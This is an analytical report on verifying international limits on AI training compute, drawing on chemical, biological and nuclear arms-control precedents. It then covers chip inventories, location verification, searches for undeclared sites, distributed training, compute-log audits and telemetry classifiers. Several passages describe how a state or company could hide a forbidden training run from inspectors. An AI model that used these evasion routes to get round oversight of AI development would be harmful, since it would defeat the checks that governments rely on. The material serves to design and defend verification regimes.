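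That obligation is worth copying. In a data centre, the host could keep model weights hidden if it offered another way to establish which job the chips had run. The treaty also permits the host to log off computers. A chemical inspector loses little when this happens, because the forbidden substance is in a tank, but an inspector of AI work would lose access to most of the evidence.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for less formal missions, which the OPCW has sent over the past decade to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. Some officials and analysts have worried that the right to request one loses credibility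 if no state uses it.

A compute agreement could reduce this problem by making random short-notice visits routine. A state would then not have to accuse a rival publicly to get a site inspected. The agreement could reserve challenge inspections for sites outside the routine system.

The OPCW's report also shows how practical obstacles can weaken a legal right. By May 2025, 51 member states had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use. For 107 states, the OPCW had no information about which radio frequencies its teams could use. Only three-quarters of members either required no visa or had issued or promised the required two-year visas. Delays from such obstacles would matter even more for computing, since an owner can stop a job and delete its files much faster than anyone could clear out a chemical plant.

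Syria illustrates the limits of checking declared sites. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW spent years questioning gaps in its declaration. The government fell in December 2024, and the new one let inspectors interview former weapons experts. Their accounts supported the OPCW's earlier conclusion that Syria had not declared its whole programme, according to *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (OPCW, 2026). Joint teams also visited eight undeclared locations that might have been part of the programme. A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that there might be more than a hundred further sites (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

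The inspectors had worked out from inconsistencies that the declaration was incomplete, but they still did not know where everything was. They got full access to people and places only after a new government took power. An inspector who found inconsistencies in a state's chip numbers could likewise go years without locating the missing chips, and interviews and whistleblowers would then matter as much as instruments.

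### Biological weapons: the protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections were unlikely to catch a determined cheater and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk.

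Both objections follow partly from the technology. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A legitimate factory may already have everything needed to make a forbidden batch. Inspectors might want a sample to find out what a tank contained, and a drug company's sample could include a microbe that took years to develop. American drug makers had opposed routine visits to their plants for this reason.

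The article also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls among the causes of the failure, so better inspection equipment alone would probably not have saved the protocol. It draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biotechnology with missiles in fixed silos. Silos are large and have no civilian use, but biotechnology is part of ordinary industry, so inspecting for weapons also means inspecting companies that have nothing to do with them.

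The largest AI clusters are as easy to see as missile silos, but like fermenters, they can do commercial and military work on the same equipment. Rules about the number of chips or the size of a run rely on that visibility. Rules about purpose, such as a cap on capabilities research, require inspectors to examine the work itself, and are likely to meet the objections that companies and governments raised in 2001. Designers of an agreement would benefit from settling with companies beforehand what inspectors may see, and from testing the procedure at working data centres.

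### Telling one missile from another

Missile inspectors had an easier question to answer than inspectors of AI compute clusters would. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

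The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the pattern of neutron counts around the canister differed. Inspectors could compare the readings with the pattern expected from an SS-25 without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked. The negotiators had found a property that distinguished the permitted missile from the forbidden one and revealed little else. Designers of compute inspections can look for similar properties, such as the amount of data passing between servers, which is much greater in most large training runs than when a model answers users.

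A treaty that limits warheads themselves needs a more revealing measurement. A warhead's gamma-ray spectrum depends on its materials and construction, so a full reading could expose parts of its design. In the 1980s and 1990s, American laboratories began to develop information barriers, which take the full measurement but show inspectors only a yes or no.

Two such systems protect the measurement in different ways:

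- **TRIS**, the Trusted Radiation Identification System from Sandia National Laboratories, first measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and stores its spectrum as a template. It then compares other warheads with the template and shows a green or red light.
- **CIVET**, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology from Brookhaven National Laboratory, uses a more precise gamma-ray detector with a specially built computer. The computer has no permanent memory, so switching it off erases the secret data.

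Both systems depend on a box that each side has its own reason to distrust. The host fears that the box could store or transmit its secrets, and wants to inspect it closely before and after use. The inspector fears that the host could make it show a green light for a fake. Whichever side handles the box last could tamper with it. No treaty has used either system, although governments have tested information barriers in exercises. An isolated auditing environment for AI records would face the same problem with far more complicated electronics.

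### Zero-knowledge warhead verification

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that does not need the trusted box because it never records the secret. A machine fires neutrons through a warhead at detectors on the other side. Denser or thicker parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through, so the detector counts would normally form an image of the warhead's interior.

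The host prevents this by secretly loading each detector with a starting count, equal to a target agreed by both sides minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead. Suppose the target is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons reach a certain detector. The host starts that detector at 600. It starts another detector, which 700 neutrons reach, at 300. After the measurement, every detector reads about 1,000. The inspector sees a flat result with only random variation and learns nothing about the shape inside.

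If the host presents a fake that lets 550 neutrons reach the first detector, the reading will be about 1,150. The host could try to hide this by starting the detector at 450. To catch false starting counts, the two sides test the suspect warhead alongside a reference warhead that both accept as genuine. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on which warhead. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use that set on the genuine warhead and get the wrong total. Over five rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection every time is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent.

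The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they can store a count without electronics. In 2016 members of the same group showed that the principle worked on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but they did not test it on real warheads. The method needs a genuine reference warhead, which the inspector has to obtain without learning its design, perhaps by picking it at random from a deployed missile.

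The AI equivalent is comparing hashes to check whether a cluster is running an approved model. A new experiment has no reference to compare it with, so an inspector has to establish that the work satisfies a rule, and the proofs have to come from mathematics instead of physics.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with good instruments, the parties to an agreement must decide how often inspectors should use them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

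According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt the government should accept, not the result of a technical calculation. More visits would have given the Americans more assurance and, from the Soviet point of view, more opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspections.

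A hypothetical example shows how little separated the two positions. If seismologists could not explain 100 tremors in a year and one of them was a secret test, three inspections at randomly chosen tremor sites would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Good seismic data would improve both odds by pointing to the most suspicious sites, but neither three nor seven inspections would come close to guaranteeing detection.

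The IAEA makes the same kind of choice more openly. Its glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common detection probabilities for deciding how many items to sample. It also separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognising it as false. If each is 50 percent, inspectors will detect a single false item a quarter of the time.

Shavit's figure of 770 chip inspections a year also depends on choosing a target, in this case a 90 percent chance of detection. By the same formula, a 50 percent chance would take about 230 inspections and a 99 percent chance about 1,540. A government cannot use the formula to decide which of these is enough. If negotiators first agreed on the violation they most wanted to catch and the chance of missing it they could accept, they could calculate the number of visits instead of bargaining over it.

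Governments may want much more certainty about AI than they needed about nuclear tests. Some nuclear agreements were acceptable partly because each side could still destroy the other even if it missed some cheating. *War on the Rocks* warns that a large enough lead in AI might give one side a lasting advantage. A lagging state could then find even a small chance of an undetected training run intolerable, while the leading state would have little reason to accept inspections.

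### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical traces that are hard for a cheater to remove. Plutonium emits neutrons, and particles of enriched uranium can remain in a room for years. According to Help Net Security, software leaves nothing to weigh or count. A running cluster draws power and produces heat, so inspectors can tell that it is working hard, but they learn little from these signals about whether the work is allowed. Once the owner has deleted the files, the chips may hold no trace of them. Inspectors of computing therefore have to arrange for someone to make reliable records during the work.

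Centrifuges and fermenters, like compute clusters, can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. The IAEA schedules its visits to a centrifuge plant around the time the plant would need to produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. But a cluster can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in minutes, and switch back before inspectors arrive. Inspectors who visit occasionally can therefore confirm how many chips there are, but not what the chips ran between visits.

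Secrecy is a deeper problem because the code, data and weights that best show what a company did are often also its most valuable secrets. A missile inspector needed only a pattern of neutron counts, so the warhead's design could stay hidden. If a company shielded its code, data and weights as a chemical plant shields its recipes, the inspector would have little to examine. Even a short answer can reveal more than the parties intended. *War on the Rocks* gives the example of regular compliance reports that together show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could store these reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

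Finally, material accounting works for plutonium because stealing 8 kg leaves 8 kg less in the store. Inspectors cannot account for models this way, because copying a model leaves the original in place, but they can account for chip time. If a chip spends an hour at full speed on a secret job, it cannot spend that hour on the declared one, and the owner has to explain the missing work.

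## Finding and counting the chips

An account of chip time is only useful if it covers all the chips. The verifier therefore has to list the chips that exist, check where they are, and search for sites missing from the list.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The size of the forbidden run determines how small a site the verifier has to find. In real training runs, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic speed is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40 percent of its peak. The length of a run is then

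days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, takes about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, takes 100,000 H100s the same time.

Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If it reaches the same fraction of its peak as the H100, its useful speed is about 9 × 10^14, and 1,000 of them would finish the smaller run in 13 days. A violator who is willing to wait can also manage with far fewer chips:

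| Size of run | Chip | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | H100 | 1,000 | 79 | 26 |
| 10^24 FLOP | B200 | 440 | 35 | 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 100,000 | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | B200 | 44,000 | 3,500 | 1,200 |

Seferis and Fist's method for cloud providers aims to make a hidden run take at least three years. By that standard, a verifier enforcing a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP has to find any site with about 1,200 or more B200s. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier has to find sites with as few as 12 B200s, which fit in two servers.

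Baker and colleagues designed their methods to find much larger workloads, which they describe as thousands of chips working for several months. By the same formula, 3,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A regime that reliably found workloads of that size could still miss a run several times larger than the draft treaty allows.

### Building the inventory

It is easiest to start counting at the factory, because few companies make advanced chips. The verifier can compare the number of chips produced with the number sold, and compare the sales records with what each buyer declares. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, possibly with an exemption for buyers of small quantities. Each chip would need a serial number or other identifier that is hard to fake.

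Inspectors can account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Suppose a company bought 10,000 H100s. Inspectors count 9,700 in its racks and storerooms and see proof that it destroyed 100. The other 200 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five months, so the company has to explain what happened to them.

Random sampling works for chips as it does for commitments. If 1 percent of the chips on the list are not where they should be, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can only sample chips on the list, so no amount of sampling will reveal a batch that a factory left out of its production records.

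According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They could also seal the racks after the count. The main obstacle is political, since the owner or its government has to let the inspectors in.

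Many data centres already have security cameras. For use in verification, the cameras would have to show signs of any tampering, and inspectors would check them on site. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking building plans, as the IAEA does, to rule out hidden rooms with more chips.

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. An inventory that accounted for 99 percent of a stock of 2 million could still allow a serious violation, because the missing 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

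Smuggling adds to the gap. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a claim by Senator Mike Rounds' office that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled transactions of more than $100 million. At $30,000 per H100, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. Smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, so the actual number may be lower.

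### Locating a chip by its response time

Inspectors cannot visit every chip often, so several proposals would check chips over the internet between visits. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found methods based on response time the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how they work. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

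No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 km away. That rules out mainland China. In practice, signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre, and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down the area.

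A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may have delayed the reply deliberately. But the owner cannot make a distant chip's reply travel faster than light. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is roughly where it should be than at finding one that has disappeared.

Location verification would not require new chips, only a firmware update from Nvidia, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy would be about 20 miles at best. An inspector could not reliably tell which of two neighbouring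 data centres held a chip. Nor would the location show who was using it, since a Chinese company could rent a chip that had never left Malaysia.

The method also assumes that the right chip sent the reply. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device near the landmark could reply in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protection of the key as the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. They recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but an international inventory would have to distinguish between millions of chips.

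### Tracking products and laws in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most developed commercial product of this kind. According to Nvidia, data centre operators install a free program on their servers to report the chips' power use, temperature and faults. The program also collects signed measurements from the chips, and an Nvidia service checks daily that nobody has tampered with their configuration. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates the chips' location from server data and communication delays. According to TechSpot, the software cannot switch a chip off.

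The signed checks work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s but cannot prove their identity this way. This is a limit of the product rather than the chip, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was originally optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. By Nvidia's count, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to 5 to 7 percent of estimated H100 shipments in 2024. Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked the figure, and that Nvidia has not announced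 a start date or the consequences of refusing.

An international inventory could not rely on Fleet Intelligence alone, because server owners install it themselves, and a server without it sends no reports. A verifier would need Nvidia's sales records to notice that the server was missing.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to be covered by a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

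The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, had described such requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that basic tracking is impossible.

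The bill leaves the choice of method to the government. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says this option would suit data centres with no internet connection, where a landmark server could not reach the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text does not require random or short-notice audits. Owners who could predict an audit could move chips before it.

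The same version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirements. Rehman calculates that more advanced security features might not become compulsory for about four years. The department could also record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not have to.

Such a record would help a future international verifier, but it would have large gaps. The act covers chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country, so the record would omit those in American data centres. It would also omit chips that Chinese companies such as Huawei design for their home market. An agreement between the United States and China would need an inventory of these chips too.

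### Searching for undeclared sites

If chips are missing from the inventory, the verifier can look for the building that houses them. Satellites can photograph large construction projects, and infrared images can reveal heat from cooling systems. Baker and colleagues consider such images useful but not sufficient, because a state could build a data centre underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of facility.

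Electricity use has a similar weakness, since factories and many other buildings also draw a lot of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, which is hard to hide from anyone with access to a power company's records. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only 0.7 megawatts for the chips, which would not stand out in an industrial area.

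Supplier records can provide further clues, because data centres need specialised equipment besides AI chips, and the manufacturers of that equipment know where they delivered it. Inspectors could also consult news reports and social media posts about construction sites, or check whether a company's spending matches its declared activities. Documents can be forged, but then more people have to keep the secret.

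Baker and colleagues argue that evading one detection method can expose a violator to another. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, so a state trying to avoid satellites might have to hire one of them, and the company's employees could report the project. The clues are therefore most useful in combination. An unexplained power connection may mean little by itself, but it would justify an inspection if cooling equipment had gone to the same address.

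*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data centres, but predicts that chip tracking will be more reliable because chips come from a narrow supply chain and a secret data centre may be difficult to detect. If several sites can work together on one training run, finding only one may also reveal little about the whole operation.

### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

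National intelligence agencies can search for chips without the other state's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computer systems. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that need the prover's cooperation. But agencies may be unwilling to reveal how they found something, and other countries may not trust their claims. States with weaker agencies would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

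Inspectors can also interview employees, asking narrow questions agreed in advance and checking their answers for inconsistencies. Such interviews protect most company secrets and require no new technology. However, employees could coordinate a false story, and Baker and colleagues are unsure how often inspectors would detect it. Better lie detectors might help, but the researchers do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

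A whistleblower programme relies on someone deliberately reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, because they can't report a false declaration they don't know about. Regular in-person meetings with the verifier would make employees harder to silence. Anonymous reporting channels and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward.

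The US Senate has passed a bill with similar incentives, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, though it still needed House approval at the time of the vote. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people who report illegal chip exports would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. The government would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report.

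A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 percent. A state could reduce the chance further by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely.

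AI may also make secrecy easier by automating more of the research and engineering. Some of the people who build and maintain data centres would probably still know about the hardware, but they might not know what it was running. Even so, if one of them reported that chips had arrived at an undeclared site, inspectors would have a place to visit.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips, called nodes, each process different data and exchange their results over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that this was a likely way to evade a ban on large runs, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

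The draft treaty limited unregistered clusters to 16 H100s, and it already counted chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network, wherever they were. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that inspectors would have struggled to enforce this, because if they found a single node below the limit, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

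A MIRI researcher built a simulator that uses published experiments to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales. As a result, MIRI added a second limit to the draft, which now also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

This matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The original rule would have allowed an unregistered node to hold 48 chips with as much memory as an H100 but a third of its speed, while the new rule allows 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires the violator to use five times as many nodes.

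MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of nodes and concludes that it would be unlikely to stay secret. It argues that most chips would already be in the inventory when the treaty took effect. Technicians would also have to visit every site, and any of them could report the operation. Random inspections might find evidence linking one node to the others, although the violator could disguise the network traffic.

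That argument is much weaker for a run just above the treaty's ceiling. By the formula above, 79 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in a year, and they would fit into five nodes of up to 16 chips. Even if slow connections wasted half the computing, ten nodes would be enough. A few technicians could maintain them, and fewer than 200 chips would have to be missing from the inventory. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier, but the run would still violate the treaty.

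The argument for larger runs is also open to doubt. The simulator predicts results for networks far larger than any in the experiments, and MIRI published its conclusions before releasing the full study. Better methods could reduce how much data nodes need to exchange. The 20,000 H100s missing from an inventory that was 99 percent complete would fill 1,250 nodes. Even with half of their computing wasted, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

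Baker and colleagues think that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers could still work against scattered sites, whereas satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings would be much less useful. A verifier worried about distributed training would therefore gain more from tracing the last few percent of chips than from improving the search for large buildings.

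## Auditing a company's records of its computing

After a verifier learns which chips a company has, it must still find out what they were used for. This is easiest when the company willingly shares its records, even if a competitor or regulator would not accept its word alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future.

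On 10 November 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company would regularly report how it divided its computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the computing it can see matched the reported allocation, and that the company used no other computing. He would like companies to publish the results, but considers the checking more important. A week later, Larsen and Dean set out a procedure.

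### What the log contains

Under Larsen and Dean's procedure, the company keeps a database of all the computing it uses. The basic unit is the GPU-hour, or one AI chip working for one hour. Every entry gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | User | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
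| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal key | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the data feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript | The workloads it monitors |

One hypothetical entry describes a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry lists the employee, the training script and a dataset of web pages, so an auditor who doubts the job's label knows which files to ask for.

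The company does not keep transcripts for customers whose data it has promised not to store. The log would still show the customer's account, the model and the number of tokens, but nobody could check later what the customer had used the model for. A contractor doing research for the company could look like any other customer.

The links let an auditor follow a chain of work, which matters because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) can start jobs themselves. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes such tracing on a Harvard research cluster of more than 1,740 computers. For nearly four weeks in July 2026, the researchers recorded the programs running on the machines where users log in. They attributed a program to an agent if it descended from a known agent tool such as Claude Code, and to a human if it descended from a terminal session with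 no agent in between. Agents were a minority of users but accounted for a substantial share of the jobs and computing.

This method depends on a list of known agent tools. If someone started an agent that isn't on the list from a terminal, the method would count its work as human. An AI company may build many of its own tools, so its auditor would have to keep the list up to date.

### One unit for different chips

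To add up hours on different chips, the company converts them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. A B200 performs about 2.25 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one hour on a B200 would count as about 2.25 H100-equivalent hours.

However, the ratio depends on which property one compares. Suppose an older chip does arithmetic at a third of the H100's speed but reads its memory at 60 percent of the H100's speed. Arithmetic speed usually matters more in training, while memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users. If a company has 10,000 H100s doing research and 30,000 of the older chips serving customers, research takes 50 percent of its computing by arithmetic speed but only 36 percent by memory speed. The company could report the lower figure without changing what any of its chips do.

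Larsen and Dean therefore want every report to state the conversion ratios. A regulator would also need all companies to use the same ratios. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in accounting create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make the rules consistent across companies and countries without discouraging companies from reducing risks.

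### Reconciling the log with the chips

The auditor can then compare the log with the chip inventory. Take an invented company with 20,000 H100s and 10,000 B200s, and a reporting period of two weeks, or 336 hours:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 6,720,000 | 3,360,000 |
| Logged as work | 6,300,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Logged as idle | 420,000 | 224,000 |
| Missing from the log | 0 | 336,000 |

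The gap equals 1,000 B200s for the full two weeks, or about 5 percent of the company's computing in H100-equivalents. The explanation may be harmless, such as a fault in the logging software or a batch of new chips that nobody has switched on. Larsen and Dean count new racks as idle, so the company should have logged them, but the auditor could confirm the second explanation by checking delivery dates and visiting the racks.

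If no explanation holds up, the auditor can calculate what the missing chips could have done. At a realistic speed, 1,000 B200s perform about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compute accounting aims to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This company could not show this under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same gap would have to continue for about three and a half years to allow a violation.

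A log can also add up and still be false, because the company could run a forbidden job and record the chips as idle. Idle time is more than 6 percent of the total in this example and 7 percent in one of Larsen and Dean's sample disclosures, which is enough to hide a sizeable job. The auditor can find omissions by reconciling the log, but needs other evidence to find false entries.

The inventory also has to include rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, based on power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures. An auditor could compare a company's declared total with such an estimate, which might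 reveal an undeclared data centre but probably not 1,000 undeclared chips.

### What the company publishes

Next, AI tools and human reviewers sort the entries into capabilities research and other uses. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Larsen and Dean also want the report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 research projects that the company does not count as capabilities work. Projects that use more computing would be more likely to appear. If 10 percent of the computing in this category had the wrong label, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 5 percent, the chance would be 79 percent, and drawing a new sample every two weeks would raise it. But readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled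 project from the company's description.

The first disclosures could be part of the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their staff more carefully to avoid signing a false statement. But executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

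### How large the error might be

Larsen and Dean do not think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They identify seven points of attack. Two that especially worry them are companies using outside computing and mislabelling capabilities research, because both could happen without an explicit lie. For example, staff might gradually start describing their projects in whatever terms keep the reported share low. Larsen and Dean would make companies state explicitly that they do neither.

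They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. This figure is a projection, not a result from a real audit. How much an error of that size matters depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported spending 20 percent on capabilities research, about the share in Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown, might really be spending 26 percent. That would still be far below the 64 percent in their example without a slowdown.

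Even a 1 percent error in a large cluster's yearly total could hide a run far above the draft treaty's limit, so disclosures of this accuracy are better suited to caps on shares than to limits on individual runs.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

An auditor can make the log harder to falsify by comparing it with records the company does not control. When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps its own record of the hours for billing, so the developer could not hide a job unless the provider also falsified its records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that data already widely available to providers is probably enough to verify how much computing a workload used. It also recommends that providers check the identity of any customer who wants hardware that could efficiently train a frontier model.

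Providers know much less about the purpose of the work. They largely cannot verify detailed claims about a workload without seeing the customer's confidential code or data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how encryption and contracts limit this access.

The article also notes that if a provider monitors customers' data without a purpose of its own, U.S. courts may treat it as an agent of the government. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches could then apply. This objection is weaker for billing records, because providers need them to run their business.

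A provider's records are most useful when the provider is independent of the developer. But Google supplies chips to its own AI laboratory, and a company that builds its own data centres has no outside provider. In these cases, the auditor needs evidence from the equipment itself.

### What power and memory readings reveal

AI chips already produce readings, called telemetry, that help operators find faults. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using telemetry to classify workloads, with either hand-written rules or a machine-learning classifier. It adds that an auditor would have more confidence that the telemetry came from the right chips if the hardware authenticated it.

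In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much an auditor could learn from ordinary chip readings. Their classifier reads nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the server. It has no access to the code, weights or data. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation has these counters, and reading them does not noticeably slow the work. Another system, WAVE, uses more detailed counters but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

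*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a blog post about the results, reports that the classifier was 98 percent accurate at identifying training. The tests covered nine chip models and twenty kinds of disguise, such as slowing the chips down or mixing training with harmless work. This is good evidence that telemetry can help enforce a rule against all training, at least when whoever is doing the training does not know how the classifier works.

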